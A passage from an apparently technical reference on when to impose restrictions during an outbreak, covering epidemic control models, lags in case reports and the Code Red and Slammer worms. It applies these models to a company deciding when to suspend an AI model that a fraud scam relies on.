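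Morris and colleagues therefore recommend strong, early and, if possible, sustained action rather than trying to hit the theoretical optimum. If a government has missed the best time to start a complete lockdown but active cases have not yet peaked, no other policy starting then can produce a lower peak than a complete lockdown.

Their case for acting early is about the risk of error, and a single short restriction can still come far too early. A two-week suspension starting when 1% of the pool have become victims would leave the scam's peak at 14.9%, almost as high as with no suspension (again this reference's calculation).

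### Holding cases at the capacity limit

When a hospital has enough beds for everyone who is ill, lowering the peak further helps little. Miclo, Spiro and Weibull (2020), in *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint*, therefore treat capacity as a limit on active cases and look for the way to stay within it that requires the smallest reduction in transmission, added up over time. They set no fixed limit on how long restrictions may last.

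The cheapest policy imposes no restrictions until active cases reach the limit set by hospital capacity. The government then immediately tightens the rules enough that each case infects one other person on average. As fewer people remain susceptible, it can gradually relax the rules while active cases stay at the limit, lifting the last restrictions at the herd immunity threshold. Miclo and colleagues call this "filling the box" because it uses the full capacity for as long as the restrictions last. Restricting earlier would add to the cost and leave beds empty, but would only postpone the problem.

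Suppose the bank's fraud team can handle active cases equal to 5% of the pool. In the scam, the company would wait until active cases reached that level, cut the spread by 44%, and then gradually lift the restriction over the next 34 days (this reference's own calculation). An ordinary suspension is too blunt for this, but the company might manage something similar with usage limits.

This policy uses capacity itself as the trigger, so setting the trigger doesn't require knowing R0. It does require an up-to-date count of active cases and restrictions that take effect immediately. Miclo and colleagues suggest setting the limit below the true capacity to allow for risk. They also list reasons to act earlier: a vaccine may arrive soon while infections do harm even when beds are available, harm may increase gradually before capacity runs out, or mild restrictions may cause very little disruption.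 Several of these could apply to fraud, since every victim loses money even if the bank isn't overwhelmed.

Molina and Rapaport (2022), in *An optimal feedback control that minimizes the epidemic peak*, start from a fixed budget of restrictions instead of a fixed capacity. The budget is strength multiplied by time, as in the work of Britton and Leskelä, and the aim is the lowest peak. The best policy has the same shape as filling the box, and holds active cases at

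I = P/(1 + γQ)

where Q is the budget in days of complete lockdown. For the scam, a budget of two complete days of suspension per week for seven weeks (14 in all) could hold active cases at about 3.6%, if the company spread it as a varying partial limit over those weeks. A complete two-week suspension uses the same budget but leaves a peak of 7.8%. The earlier rule for repeated lockdowns approaches the same 3.6% as the company divides the two weeks into more and shorter suspensions. These comparisons are this reference's own calculations.

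Molina and Rapaport argue that their policy is also more robust than Morris and colleagues' policy. If a government chooses the wrong level, active cases still peak at that level, and the error changes only how much restriction is needed. This advantage depends on being able to exceed the budget, because a government that had to stop when the budget ran out would face a rebound.

People may also become more careful as infections rise, which slows the outbreak without any official restriction. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2025) includes this response and calculates the cost of holding active cases at the limit. It shows that this policy is feasible, but doesn't prove that it still has the lowest cost.

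*Optimal control for a SIR model with limited hospitalised patients* (Balderrama, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) examines how a government can protect hospitals and minimize total infections with a limited amount of restrictions. When hospital capacity matters, the best policy is to wait until active cases reach the capacity limit, hold them there, impose a strict lockdown and then lift the restrictions.

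In one example, R0 is 1.5, the average infectious period is ten days and no more than 3% of the population may be infectious at once. The budget allows 40 days of strict lockdown. Active cases reach the limit on day 213, and holding them there uses more than half of the budget. The strict lockdown starts on day 287 and lasts 16.5 days. A longer strict lockdown that starts earlier uses the same budget but leads to more infections. The best time to start the strict lockdown is about four days before the population would have reached the herd immunity threshold. This is still the late timing that minimizes total infections, and holding cases at the limit before then keeps hospitals within capacity.

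## Lockdown decisions that weigh the cost of restrictions against the cost of infections

Most of the results so far assume a fixed length or budget of restrictions and show how best to use it. But a government can extend a lockdown, or impose another, if it accepts the cost. A third group of models therefore assigns a cost to each infection and each day of restrictions to find the policy with the lowest total. Some also include a fixed cost for switching restrictions on, such as the expense of moving office staff to home working. These models can determine whether to restrict at all and when to stop, as well as when to start.

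### Optimal stopping

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing when to take a costly step while the future is uncertain. Suppose a company sees the first reports of a scam that relies on its AI model. Each day it can suspend the model or wait. If it waits, the scam may spread, or it may die out and make suspension unnecessary. The company should suspend the model as soon as the expected total cost of doing so is no higher than the expected total cost of waiting and choosing well later.

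Mathematicians find that moment by working backwards. They start with the states in which the outbreak is over and there is nothing left to decide, then solve the states one infection or recovery away from those, and so on back to the first case. They end up with a label, "act" or "wait", for every possible state of the outbreak.

Economists use the same method for investments, and call the right to act later a "real option". They usually conclude that a step with an unrecoverable cost should wait until its benefits clearly exceed that cost. This might seem to favour a late lockdown.

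### Early or never

*Optimal timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions during an epidemic* (Huberts and Thijssen, 2023) comes to the opposite conclusion. It uses a random version of the SIR model, extended to an SIRD model with a group for people who die. Infections, recoveries and deaths happen to one person at a time, at random moments, so a small outbreak can die out by chance. The government has an option to enter a lockdown and, once in it, an option to leave.

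In the main example, R0 is 3, a lockdown halves it to 1.5, and the average infectious period is ten days. The model population is 500, and each person represents 0.2% of a country. An active case costs £4,000 a day and a lockdown costs £18,840 a day. Starting the lockdown costs a further £2 million, and ending it is free.

The government should start the lockdown soon after the first infections. A short wait can be worthwhile when there are hardly any cases, because the outbreak may end by itself. The lockdown should continue until almost nobody is infectious or almost nobody is susceptible. But if the government discovers the outbreak when many people are already infectious, it should never impose a lockdown.

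Huberts and Thijssen explain that slowing the spread has the greatest benefit at the start, when nearly all the infections are still to come. Later there are fewer left to prevent, but starting a lockdown costs just as much. In a rough calculation for this reference, which ignores chance, deaths and discounting, a lockdown that starts with the first case and lasts until the outbreak is nearly over reduces the final size from 94% to 58% of the population. It prevents about 180 infections, which would have cost £7.1 million. The lockdown costs less, about £6.2 million including seven months of running costs. If the same lockdown starts when active cases peak, it prevents only about 53 infections, worth £2.1 million, which barely covers the cost of starting it, even without the running costs.

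The result therefore depends heavily on the fixed cost of starting a lockdown, which in the example equals 106 days of lockdown. When Huberts and Thijssen cut this cost by 99% for second and later lockdowns, the government should impose a new one whenever infections are rising, unless it would lift a lockdown in the same situation. "Early or never" thus applies mainly to restrictions with a high fixed cost. *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19* (2021) provides a counterexample to "never". In that study, starting 13 weeks late raises deaths by 85% over about two years but is still much better than having no lockdown.

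Faster spread doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a lockdown. When Huberts and Thijssen raise R0 from 3 to 5 and still assume that a lockdown halves it, starting one is worthwhile in fewer situations. The halving achieves less because it reduces the share of people eventually infected only from 99% to 89% (this reference's calculation). When they test a disease that spreads and clears three times as fast with the same R0, they have to lower the fixed cost to £1.5 million, because otherwise a lockdown would almost never be worth starting.

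If they assume that the cost per patient doubles once 30% of the population is infectious, a lockdown can also be worthwhile at high case numbers. But a typical outbreak that starts from a few cases doesn't pass through those additional situations, so the advice for it stays the same. Partial restrictions are useful for leaving a lockdown gradually but not for entering one.

### Two equally good dates

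An early start and a late start can also be equally good. *How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2020) models a government choosing the first and last day of a single lockdown, assuming that a vaccine will be widely available after a year. The lockdown reduces the reproduction number from 2.5 to 0.8, but only a quarter of those able to work can do so. A longer lockdown increases the number of jobs that don't return until after the vaccine arrives. Intensive care beds are limited, and patients who need one but can't get one die.

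The result depends on how much the government would pay to prevent a death. If that amount is about 59 times annual economic output per person, two very different lockdowns have the same total cost. The table gives their costs in days of the country's normal economic output.

| | Early, long lockdown | Late, short lockdown | No lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Day 4.4 to 290.5 | Day 53.3 to 96.2 | – |
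| Cost of deaths | 38.0 | 206.8 | 269.9 |
| Output lost during the year | 177.9 | 31.9 | 4.1 |
| Output lost afterwards | 28.7 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | 244.6 | 244.6 | 275.2 |

The tie arises because the best length of a lockdown depends on when it starts. An early lockdown can keep infections very low, but this helps only if it lasts until the vaccine is nearly ready. A late lockdown can't keep them that low, so it is better kept short and used to relieve the hospitals. Intermediate plans tend to be worse than either. If the lockdown has to start on day 44, ending it on day 86.9 is exactly as good as ending it on day 222.5. If it can't start until day 84, it isn't worth having.

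The late lockdown resembles the single short lockdown that minimizes infections. In a rough simulation of the model run for this report, the late lockdown starts a few days after active cases peak, when about three-quarters of the population have caught the virus, while the early one starts when about 0.2% have.

An exact tie occurs at only one value for preventing a death, and a small change in that value can reverse the choice. If the government valued preventing a death 10% more, the early lockdown would be better by about 17 days of output, assuming the dates stayed the same (this reference's calculation). Caulkins and colleagues consider values from 10 to 150 times annual output per person, a range in which no lockdown, a short one and a long one can each be best. They conclude that two people who agree on the science can reasonably favour opposite policies.

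*Optimal control of COVID-19 infection rate considering social costs* also compares two rival strategies, but one is better than the other. In one of its 2020 calculations that include a vaccine, suppressing the virus costs $13,701 per person, while slowing its spread until most people have had the vaccine costs $8,041.

In a later version, *COVID-19 and Optimal Lockdown Strategies*, Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2022) assume a more infectious variant and a vaccine after 18 months. Under these assumptions, a country that locks down promptly should stay locked down for about 500 days, until a month or two before vaccination is complete.

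### Why the models disagree

*Optimal Dynamic Control of an Epidemic* (Kruse and Strack, 2024) finds that the best policy may be to delay restrictions substantially so that the population can build herd immunity, and that acting too early can increase deaths. The paper also identifies conditions under which restrictions should tighten to a single peak and then loosen.

The disagreement with Huberts and Thijssen is largely about what happens after restrictions end. Herd immunity is worth building up only if people will still be exposed to the disease then. In Huberts and Thijssen's model, a lockdown can last until no cases remain, and in their main example nobody brings the disease back, so people who escaped infection remain safe. When they allow infections to arrive from outside, a lockdown is worth starting in far fewer situations. It is never worthwhile if the outside source is equivalent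 to more than a twentieth of one permanently infectious person in the model's population of 500.

A vaccine can also keep people safe after a lockdown, and in other models the best policy depends on when it arrives. *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (2023) recommends strong distancing from the first day if a vaccine will arrive before the epidemic would have run its course. If a vaccine is a long way off, *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021) favours normal activity until herd immunity and more caution afterwards. *How to coordinate vaccination and social distancing to mitigate SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* (2021) similarly finds no benefit in early distancing without a vaccine, because distancing then only slows the build-up of immunity. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt prove in *Optimal Epidemic Control* (2023)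 that the best policy can change abruptly when the known arrival date of a cure changes slightly.

Switching costs are another source of disagreement. Federico and Ferrari, who also include randomness, find that a government should let the epidemic develop before it acts. Huberts and Thijssen attribute this difference to the lack of a fixed cost in that model. A government that can adjust restrictions without a fixed cost does not need to commit to a full lockdown at the outset.

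Waiting is less useful if immunity fades, because people who have recovered become susceptible again. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) models this case over the long term with an R0 of 2. If the disease is mild enough, the best policy is to do nothing. Above a certain severity, the best policy changes abruptly to halving transmission, so that each case infects about one other person, and keeping restrictions near that level indefinitely. Weaker restrictions are never the best choice. For a severe disease, even a short delay at the start can add substantially to the total cost.

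### Who bears the cost of a restriction

Some restrictions affect only infected people, while others affect everyone. Isolating patients costs more as their number grows, but closing all restaurants costs about the same whether ten people are ill or ten thousand. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference determines whether restrictions should respond to active cases.

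They write the cost per unit of time of a restriction that burdens only the infected as

c₁ + c₂iz(u) + c₃i

Here i is the number of active cases and u is the strength of the restriction. The constant c₁ is a cost that is always present, c₃ is the harm from each active case, and c₂z(u) is the cost of applying the restriction to one infected person. The function z can have any shape, provided it is never negative. For restrictions that also burden the whole population, they use

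c₁ + c₂iu + c₃i + c₄Nu

where N is the size of the population and c₄ is the cost of restricting one of its members.

With the first formula, more active cases are never a reason to tighten restrictions. The best policy is to choose the right strength at the outset and keep it constant until the outbreak nears the herd immunity threshold. For a simple model in which people gain no immunity, Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues prove that restrictions should never tighten as cases rise. For the SIR model, and for a version with a delay before people become infectious, they establish the result by computing the best policy for many combinations of parameters.

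They also compare the best policy with a common rule that imposes no restrictions below a set number of active cases and the strictest ones above it. In outbreaks that start with 2% or 4% of the population infectious and an R0 of 3.5, this rule can cost several times as much as the best policy. It comes close to the best policy only if the threshold is very low, so that restrictions start almost at once.

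With the second formula, restrictions should tighten as active cases rise. The table shows the main cases that they computed for the SIR model.

| Who bears the cost | Cost ratio | R0 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people | c₂/c₃ = 1 | 1.6 and 3.5 | Constant, continuing beyond the herd immunity threshold unless active cases are above about 50% |
| Infected people | c₂/c₃ = 10 | 1.6 and 3.5 | Constant at first, then lifted before the threshold |
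| Whole population | c₄/c₃ = 50 | Moderate | Little or nothing at first, then gradually tighter until about 35% are infectious |
| Whole population | c₄/c₃ = 50 | Higher | Some restriction even with very few cases, then gradually tighter |

The difference arises from how each restriction's cost changes with the number of active cases. If active cases double, a restriction of a given strength prevents about twice as many new infections per day. The cost of a per-case restriction also doubles, so whether it is worthwhile doesn't change. The cost of a population-wide restriction stays the same, so it can become worthwhile as cases increase.

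In a fraud campaign, banning the accounts that criminals use is close to a per-case restriction. The company should start banning them at the first report, and the number of reports shouldn't change how strict the bans are. Suspending the model affects every user, so the case count is relevant to that decision.

### A trigger based on costs

For a population-wide restriction, costs give a natural level for a count trigger. Suppose that a suspension costs honest users £2 million a day and stops all spread, and that each victim of the scam loses £400. The suspension covers its daily cost if it prevents 5,000 new victims a day. If one victim in ten reports the scam, that means 500 reports a day. In the example with a pool of one million people and an R0 of 2, the scam reaches this level when about 2.2% of the pool have become victims. This is about ten days before the best time to start a two-week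 suspension that aims for the lowest peak. (These figures are this reference's own calculation.)

This trigger requires the reporting fraction but, unlike the triggers for the lowest peak or the fewest infections, doesn't require an estimate of R0 or the size of the pool. It accounts for only one day at a time. Preventing one victim may also spare the people that victim would have drawn in, which is a reason to act sooner. But if the scam rebounds after the suspension, some victims will have been spared only temporarily, which is a reason to wait.

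Growth matters because switching on a suspension has a fixed cost. If the scam has levelled off at 5,000 victims a day, a suspension covers its daily cost but never recovers the fixed cost. If the number of new victims is instead doubling every three days, it would reach 10,000 a day within three days, and the suspension would then save £2 million a day more than it costs. A sensible rule would therefore require both a minimum number of daily reports and continuing growth. The growth condition would also help prevent a suspension that comes too late, when few potential victims are left to protect.

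Even then, suspending access at a low case count makes sense mainly if the company can keep the model offline until a filter is ready, because a suspension that has to end after two weeks may only postpone the scam.

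## Deciding from late and incomplete case reports

A count trigger comes late if fewer victims report the scam than the company expects, and slow reports delay it further. In the last example, 500 reports a day meant 5,000 new victims a day. If those reports took a week to arrive, the current number is higher, because the scam kept growing during that week.

### How late a count trigger comes

*Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the combined delay from late and incomplete reporting. Suppose new cases grow as N₀e^(rt), victims report a fraction ρ of them, and each report arrives τ days after the case. The number of reports on day t is then ρN₀e^(r(t − τ)).

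True cases reach a trigger level a when rt = ln(a/N₀). Reports reach it when r(t − τ) = ln(a/N₀) + ln(1/ρ). Solving both for t and subtracting gives

delay = ln(1/ρ)/r + τ

The table applies the formula assuming that 5% of cases are reported, first with no reporting lag and then with a ten-day lag. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 2 days |
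|---|---|---|
| Delay from under-reporting | 30 days | 8.6 days |
| The same delay in doublings | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Delay from a ten-day reporting lag | 10 days | 10 days |
| The same delay in doublings | 1.4 | 5 |
| Total delay | 40 days | 18.6 days |
| True new cases when reports reach the trigger | 54 times the trigger | 640 times the trigger |

With a reporting fraction of 5%, true cases are 20 times as numerous as reports, and a 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings at any growth rate. Faster growth therefore shortens the delay from under-reporting in days but doesn't make it less harmful. The reporting lag stays the same in days, so it spans more doublings when growth is fast. Under-reporting causes most of the damage in the slower outbreak, while the lag causes slightly more than under-reporting does in the faster one.

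A company that knew that only 5% of cases were reported could set the trigger at 5% of the intended level. If its estimate of that fraction were wrong by a factor of two, the trigger would be reached one doubling time too early or too late. Correcting for the reporting lag is harder because the company must also multiply the trigger by e^(−rτ), where r is the growth rate and τ is the lag, so even a count trigger requires an estimate of growth when reports are late.

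In the earlier example of a two-week suspension that aims for the lowest peak, the right time to act was at 17,000 reports. If reports take a week to arrive, only about 4,200 will have come in by then (our calculation). A company that waited for all 17,000 would act a week late and lose almost all the benefit.

Parag and colleagues assume that nobody knows the reporting fraction or the lag, as is common early in an outbreak. If officials can estimate the number of hidden cases, that estimate is a better guide than the reports. In *Stochastic Optimal Control of an Epidemic Under Partial Information* (2025), the best lockdown strength depends mainly on the estimated number of undetected cases and hardly at all on the number detected.

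When an outbreak is shrinking, under-reporting makes the reported count fall below a given level too soon, while the reporting lag makes it fall below that level too late. Reports therefore cross the level ln(1/ρ)/|r| − τ days before true cases do, where ρ is the share of cases reported, r is the daily growth rate and τ is the lag in days. If victims report half of all cases and the lag equals the time cases take to double or halve, the trigger is late by twice the lag when cases are rising and exactly on time when they are falling.

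Parag and colleagues also simulated 1,000 COVID-19 outbreaks with a mean reporting lag of 10.8 days and a mean reporting fraction of 38%. At every trigger level they tried, the average delay was more than six times as long during growth as during decline.

Underreporting and reporting lag can still be far from cancelling each other out. If 5% of cases are reported, reports arrive ten days late and cases halve every week, reported cases fall below the threshold for lifting a suspension 20 days before true cases do. A company that lifted the suspension then would be doing so when there were about seven times as many new victims a day as its threshold allows (again this reference's calculation).

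### How sure to be before acting

Poor data also make it unclear whether a restriction is needed at all. Parag and colleagues treat this as a choice with four possible outcomes, each with its own harms: acting when action is needed, acting when it isn't (a false alarm), waiting when action is needed (a missed action), and correctly waiting.

Let p be the probability, given the data so far, that action is needed. Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm compared with rightly waiting, and M the extra cost of a missed action compared with rightly acting. Acting now risks an expected extra cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting risks pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is at least as large as (1 − p)F, which means

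p ≥ F/(F + M)

Suppose a filter for the scam will be ready in two weeks. Suspending the model until then costs honest users £28 million, at the earlier rate of £2 million a day. If the campaign is real, the suspension spares 350,000 people a loss of £400 each, or £140 million in total. F is £28 million, M is £112 million (the £140 million less the cost of the suspension), and the threshold is 20%, so the company should suspend the model as soon as it believes there is a one-in-five chance that the campaign is real. But if it always acted at exactly that point, four suspensions in five would be false alarms, which would be hard to defend to its customers.

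The rule can be used with either trigger. For a count trigger, p is the probability that true cases exceed a chosen level. For a growth trigger, it is the probability that R or the growth rate exceeds a chosen level. If action really is needed, p rises towards the threshold as evidence accumulates. Under-reporting and lags slow this rise but don't change the threshold.

### Why growth estimates suffer too

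Late and incomplete reports also affect a growth trigger, although it doesn't require knowing the reporting fraction. Even when the lag is steady, the reports show growth as it was one lag ago, and under-reporting leaves fewer reports to measure it with.

Small numbers make growth hard to distinguish from chance. If reports rise from 10 one week to 20 the next, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so there may have been no growth at all. A rise from 100 to 200 narrows the range to between 1.6 and 2.5. (These are this reference's own calculations, which assume that victims report independently of one another.)

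Parag and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown quantity. They compare the information in the reports with the information that a complete and immediate record of infections would contain. To calculate the share that remains, they multiply each past day's reporting fraction by the proportion of that day's reports that have arrived so far, then average the results, giving more weight to days with more infectious people. In a growing outbreak, the most recent days get the most weight, but most of their reports are still missing. In the COVID-19 simulations, the remaining share was about a third as large during growth as during decline.

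The share is the same for R and for the growth rate, so switching from one measure to the other doesn't help. In steady growth at rate r, with a fraction ρ of cases reported after a fixed lag τ, the share is ρe^(−rτ). This is also the ratio of reports to true cases, so a growth estimate reaches any given precision ln(1/ρ)/r + τ late, the same delay as for a count trigger. This last step is this reference's own derivation. With 5% reporting and a seven-day doubling time, the company would become as sure of the growth rate 30 days, plus the reporting lag, later than it would with perfect data.

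Once thousands of reports have arrived, they give a precise growth rate even if they cover only 5% of cases, and the reporting lag is the only remaining problem. But a count trigger based on the wrong reporting fraction stays wrong however many reports arrive. This helps explain why the growth rate worked well as a warning in Spain, where COVID-19 data were plentiful. Llorca and colleagues found that the growth rate and R warned of most waves of hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths several weeks before case numbers did.

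Growth is hardest to detect at the start, when detecting it matters most. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, simulated 1,000 outbreaks of each of five diseases. Even with perfect reporting, detecting an upturn took at least five to ten times as long as detecting a downturn, and the delay was about as long as the average time between one infection and the next. Upturns tend to begin when there are few cases, whereas restrictions usually cause downturns when there are many.

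An average can also hide growth in one group. If a scam takes off in one country while older scams fade elsewhere, worldwide reports may show no growth. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* similarly argues that when an estimate of R combines groups with different rates of spread, an overall value of 1 can hide early signs of resurgence.

Smoothing the data reduces noise but can delay and distort growth estimates. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly had to shift two smoothed estimates by about half the average time between infections, or about four days in their Ebola simulation, to line them up with the outbreak. Their smoothed growth rates also overshot when there were few cases. A seven-day average centred on a given day isn't available until three days later, by which time a scam that doubles every three days will have doubled again.

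### Projecting cases forward

A government can forecast case reports instead of waiting for them to cross a fixed level. Beregi and Parag's algorithm does this once a week, choosing between no restrictions, social distancing that halves transmission, and a lockdown that cuts transmission by 80%. At each review it estimates R from the last five days of reports, simulates the next 12 days many times under each option, and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. In their COVID-19 simulations, it aims to keep new infections near 5,000 a day.

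Beregi and Parag compared this controller with two simpler rules. One was the fixed case threshold described in the first section. The other was a set schedule that, regardless of the data, alternated 45 days of lockdown with nine days of normal life from about day 38. They tested mean reporting lags from 3.5 to 21 days, with four levels of variation around each mean, and ran 1,000 simulated outbreaks for every combination.

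The controller did better than the fixed threshold and restricted access less than either rule did. Its performance depended heavily on the lag, as the table shows.

| Reporting conditions | Result with the projecting controller |
|---|---|
| Complete and immediate reports | Infections stay near the target |
| Mean lag of 7 days, complete reports | Higher peaks and wider swings, but still manageable |
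| Mean lag of 10.5 days, 25–30% of cases reported | Peak of about 5 times the target with weekly reviews, or 10 times with fortnightly reviews |
| Mean lag of 10.5–14 days or more, complete reports | The fixed schedule can do better, unless lags vary widely |
| Lag of 21 days for nearly every case, complete reports | Peak of 100 to 1,000 times the target |

Reporting lags that vary widely help because some reports arrive quickly even if the average lag is long. When the lag is long and nearly the same for every case, the controller has no data on recent cases.

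The number of doublings in the lag explains most of these results. Under Beregi and Parag's assumptions, COVID-19 cases double about every 2.9 days, so they grow 150-fold over a 21-day lag, or about seven doublings. Ebola cases double about every 10.6 days, so they grow only fourfold over the same lag. These doubling times and increases are this reference's own calculations. In Beregi and Parag's simulations, a 21-day lag produced Ebola peaks of four to five times the target. The schedule starts to perform better when the lag reaches about four to five doublings, which would be about two weeks for a scam that doubles every three days.

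The simulations also leave out immunity, so infections can grow without limit. This exaggerates the largest peaks for a disease, but may be realistic for a scam with a practically unlimited supply of targets.

The schedule works only if the planner already knows how fast the disease spreads and how well a lockdown works, and starts it at the right time after the first infections. A company that learns of a scam through late reports doesn't know when the scam began. The controller needs less advance knowledge. When Beregi and Parag raised R0 from 3.5 to 4.5 in the middle of an outbreak, the controller brought infections back under control.

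Under-reporting did less damage than delay, although the schedule could again do better when the reporting rate was very low and varied a lot. But Beregi and Parag adjusted the target for the average reporting rate, so their comparison leaves out the simplest effect of under-reporting: the true number of infections stays above the intended level.

In later work, Parag and colleagues measured how much longer the same controller takes to act on realistic case reports than on perfect data. For COVID-19, lockdowns started two to four weeks later but ended less than a week later. For Ebola, they started four to five weeks later and ended one to two weeks later. Ebola's delays are longer, but Ebola takes more than twice as long as COVID-19 to pass from one person to the next, so the outbreak grows less during the delay.

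In an epidemic, faster data can reduce the harm from both the disease and the restrictions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (2023) simulates a policy based on hospital tests that take 14 days to show an infection, then replaces them with rapid public tests that take two days. The switch cuts total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

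If faster data aren't available, Parag and colleagues recommend acting before the evidence is strong and accepting more false alarms. They also suggest looking for earlier signals, such as online searches. For a computer worm, network traffic may be one such signal. Account bans depend less on good data because their best strength doesn't vary with the number of cases. Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues add that adjusting such measures to the number of active cases is even less worthwhile when that number is an estimate.

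### When waiting to learn is better

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, show that waiting to respond to an outbreak can save money, because the outbreak may die out and because later data make it easier to choose the right response. This complicates the argument for acting on weak evidence, which is based on the assumption that waiting mostly lets the outbreak grow.

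They simulate a livestock disease among 1,000 farms that starts on a single farm, with an R0 of 1.5 and an average infectious period of ten days. The government can vaccinate only once, but can cover as many farms as it likes. Vaccinating a farm costs 80% as much as losing it to the disease, so vaccinating too many is expensive. The best number of farms to vaccinate depends on R0, which the government has to estimate from the outbreak itself.

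The average cost was lowest when the government waited 40 days. To find out why, Thompson and colleagues removed one reason for waiting at a time. When they looked only at outbreaks that would last more than 50 days without vaccination, the best delay was 28 days, because waiting still helped the government learn R0. When they instead gave the government the true R0 from the start, the best delay was 30 days, because the outbreak might still end by itself. With an R0 of 1.5, about two in three outbreaks that start from one case end by themselves (this reference's own calculation).

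Thompson and colleagues then designed an algorithm for deciding when to vaccinate during an outbreak. Each week it estimates R0 and simulates the cost of vaccinating now and on each possible later date, allowing for what the government would have learned by then. It recommends vaccination as soon as no later date has a lower expected cost. The 20% rule in the scam example uses a fixed cost of waiting, whereas this algorithm accounts for the government's option to act the next week with better information.

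In tests where R0 varied randomly between 0 and 5, the algorithm had a lower average cost than the best fixed triggers and led to fewer major epidemics. But those triggers also acted early, at eight farms ever infected or seven currently infected (both under 1% of farms), or 15 days after the start. The costly outbreaks that did occur tended to be worse under the algorithm, so a cautious government might still prefer a fixed trigger.

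Waiting does well in this model for several reasons:

- The outbreak has a good chance of dying out.
- The government gets only one attempt, and the right size of response depends on something it can learn.
- It learns quickly compared with the speed of spread.
- It sees every infection and recovery immediately.

The last condition does not hold here, because late or missing reports make uncertainty shrink more slowly. Thompson and colleagues say that immediate control will probably be best when uncertainty shrinks only slowly. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a vaccination campaign, so getting the decision right the first time matters less, unless switching the suspension on and off is expensive.

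Learning more may not change the choice of response either. Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, reconstructed week by week what models would have recommended during foot-and-mouth outbreaks in Britain in 2001 and Miyazaki, Japan, in 2010. With only one week of British data, the models predicted outbreaks under vaccination ten times as large as those predicted from the full data, but they already ranked vaccination as the best option. For Miyazaki, the models identified the three best options by the second week.

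In the second week of the British outbreak, the early rankings rated culling only infected farms and their dangerous contacts nearly as good as the leading options, but the full data showed that it would have performed very badly. Later rankings improved mainly from learning which farms were infected, rather than from better estimates of how the disease spread. For a scam, the equivalent might be learning which accounts and AI model the criminals use, and a company can investigate that without waiting for more victims.

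Waiting does not reduce some kinds of uncertainty. Federico and Ferrari (2020), in *Taming the spread of an epidemic by lockdown policies*, model a transmission rate that fluctuates randomly. In their simulations, when the fluctuations are larger, the best lockdown starts sooner, lasts longer and is less strict.

Faster spread also leaves less time to learn. Cases of the livestock disease initially double about every two weeks, so they double about twice during the 28-day wait. A scam that doubles every three days grows as much in six days (this reference's own calculation). If reports take a week to arrive, the company will have none from that period by day six.

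## The Code Red and Slammer worms

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help, leaves even less time for learning than a fast scam does. In two well-studied cases, the number of infected machines doubled within minutes (Code Red) and within seconds (Slammer). Both worms also fit the epidemic equations better than fraud does, because they picked their targets at random from the whole internet.

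Code Red began spreading on 19 July 2001. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses in search of Microsoft web servers with a known flaw. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that the worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours and was adding 2,000 a minute at its peak. Some administrators blocked web traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but didn't stop the worm. Most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't after six weeks.

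Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) puts its initial speed at about 4,000 scans per second from each infected machine, compared with about six for Code Red. The traffic shut down many networks in Asia, Europe and America for several hours. It also slowed the worm, which could otherwise have infected most of its targets in about three minutes.

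### A model without recovery

Hardly anyone repairs a machine within hours, so models of fast worms usually leave out the recovered group. What remains is the SI model, in which machines are either susceptible or infected, and infected machines stay infected. If i is the share of vulnerable machines infected so far, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others when nearly all of them are still susceptible. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

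i(t) = e^(β(t − T))/(1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the machines are infected.

The growth rate is β(1 − i), so it is highest at the start, as in the SIR model. New infections are proportional to i(1 − i), which is largest when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Without recoveries, active cases equal all cases so far, so active cases rise fastest when new cases peak. Active cases never decline, and they climb until the worm has infected every vulnerable machine.

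Without recoveries, R0 is infinite, the herd immunity threshold is 100%, and there is no overshoot to prevent. A temporary block that ends before anyone has repaired any machines only delays the worm, whether it starts early or late. There is therefore no longer a reason to wait until active cases peak before starting a restriction.

A block can still hold the worm back until owners have fixed the flaw. If it does, it spares every machine the worm hasn't reached when the block starts, so starting earlier is always better. If a defender waits until the worm is spreading fastest, half the vulnerable machines are already infected.

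### How quickly a block has to work

Moore and colleagues simulated Code Red to find how quickly a defence would have to act to contain it. Their simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine made ten scans per second. Their "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, spreading the news and activating the defence, so it combines the reporting lag and activation time from earlier sections. They judged each defence by the share of machines infected after 24 hours, which they considered the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a repair.

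Moore and colleagues also accounted for chance, because a worm that happens to find several targets early gets a head start on the average outbreak. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average and 80% at the 95th percentile. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% in 95% of outbreaks.

They compared two methods:

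- **Address blocking** rejects all traffic from machines known to be infected. Defenders have to detect and list each new infected machine separately.
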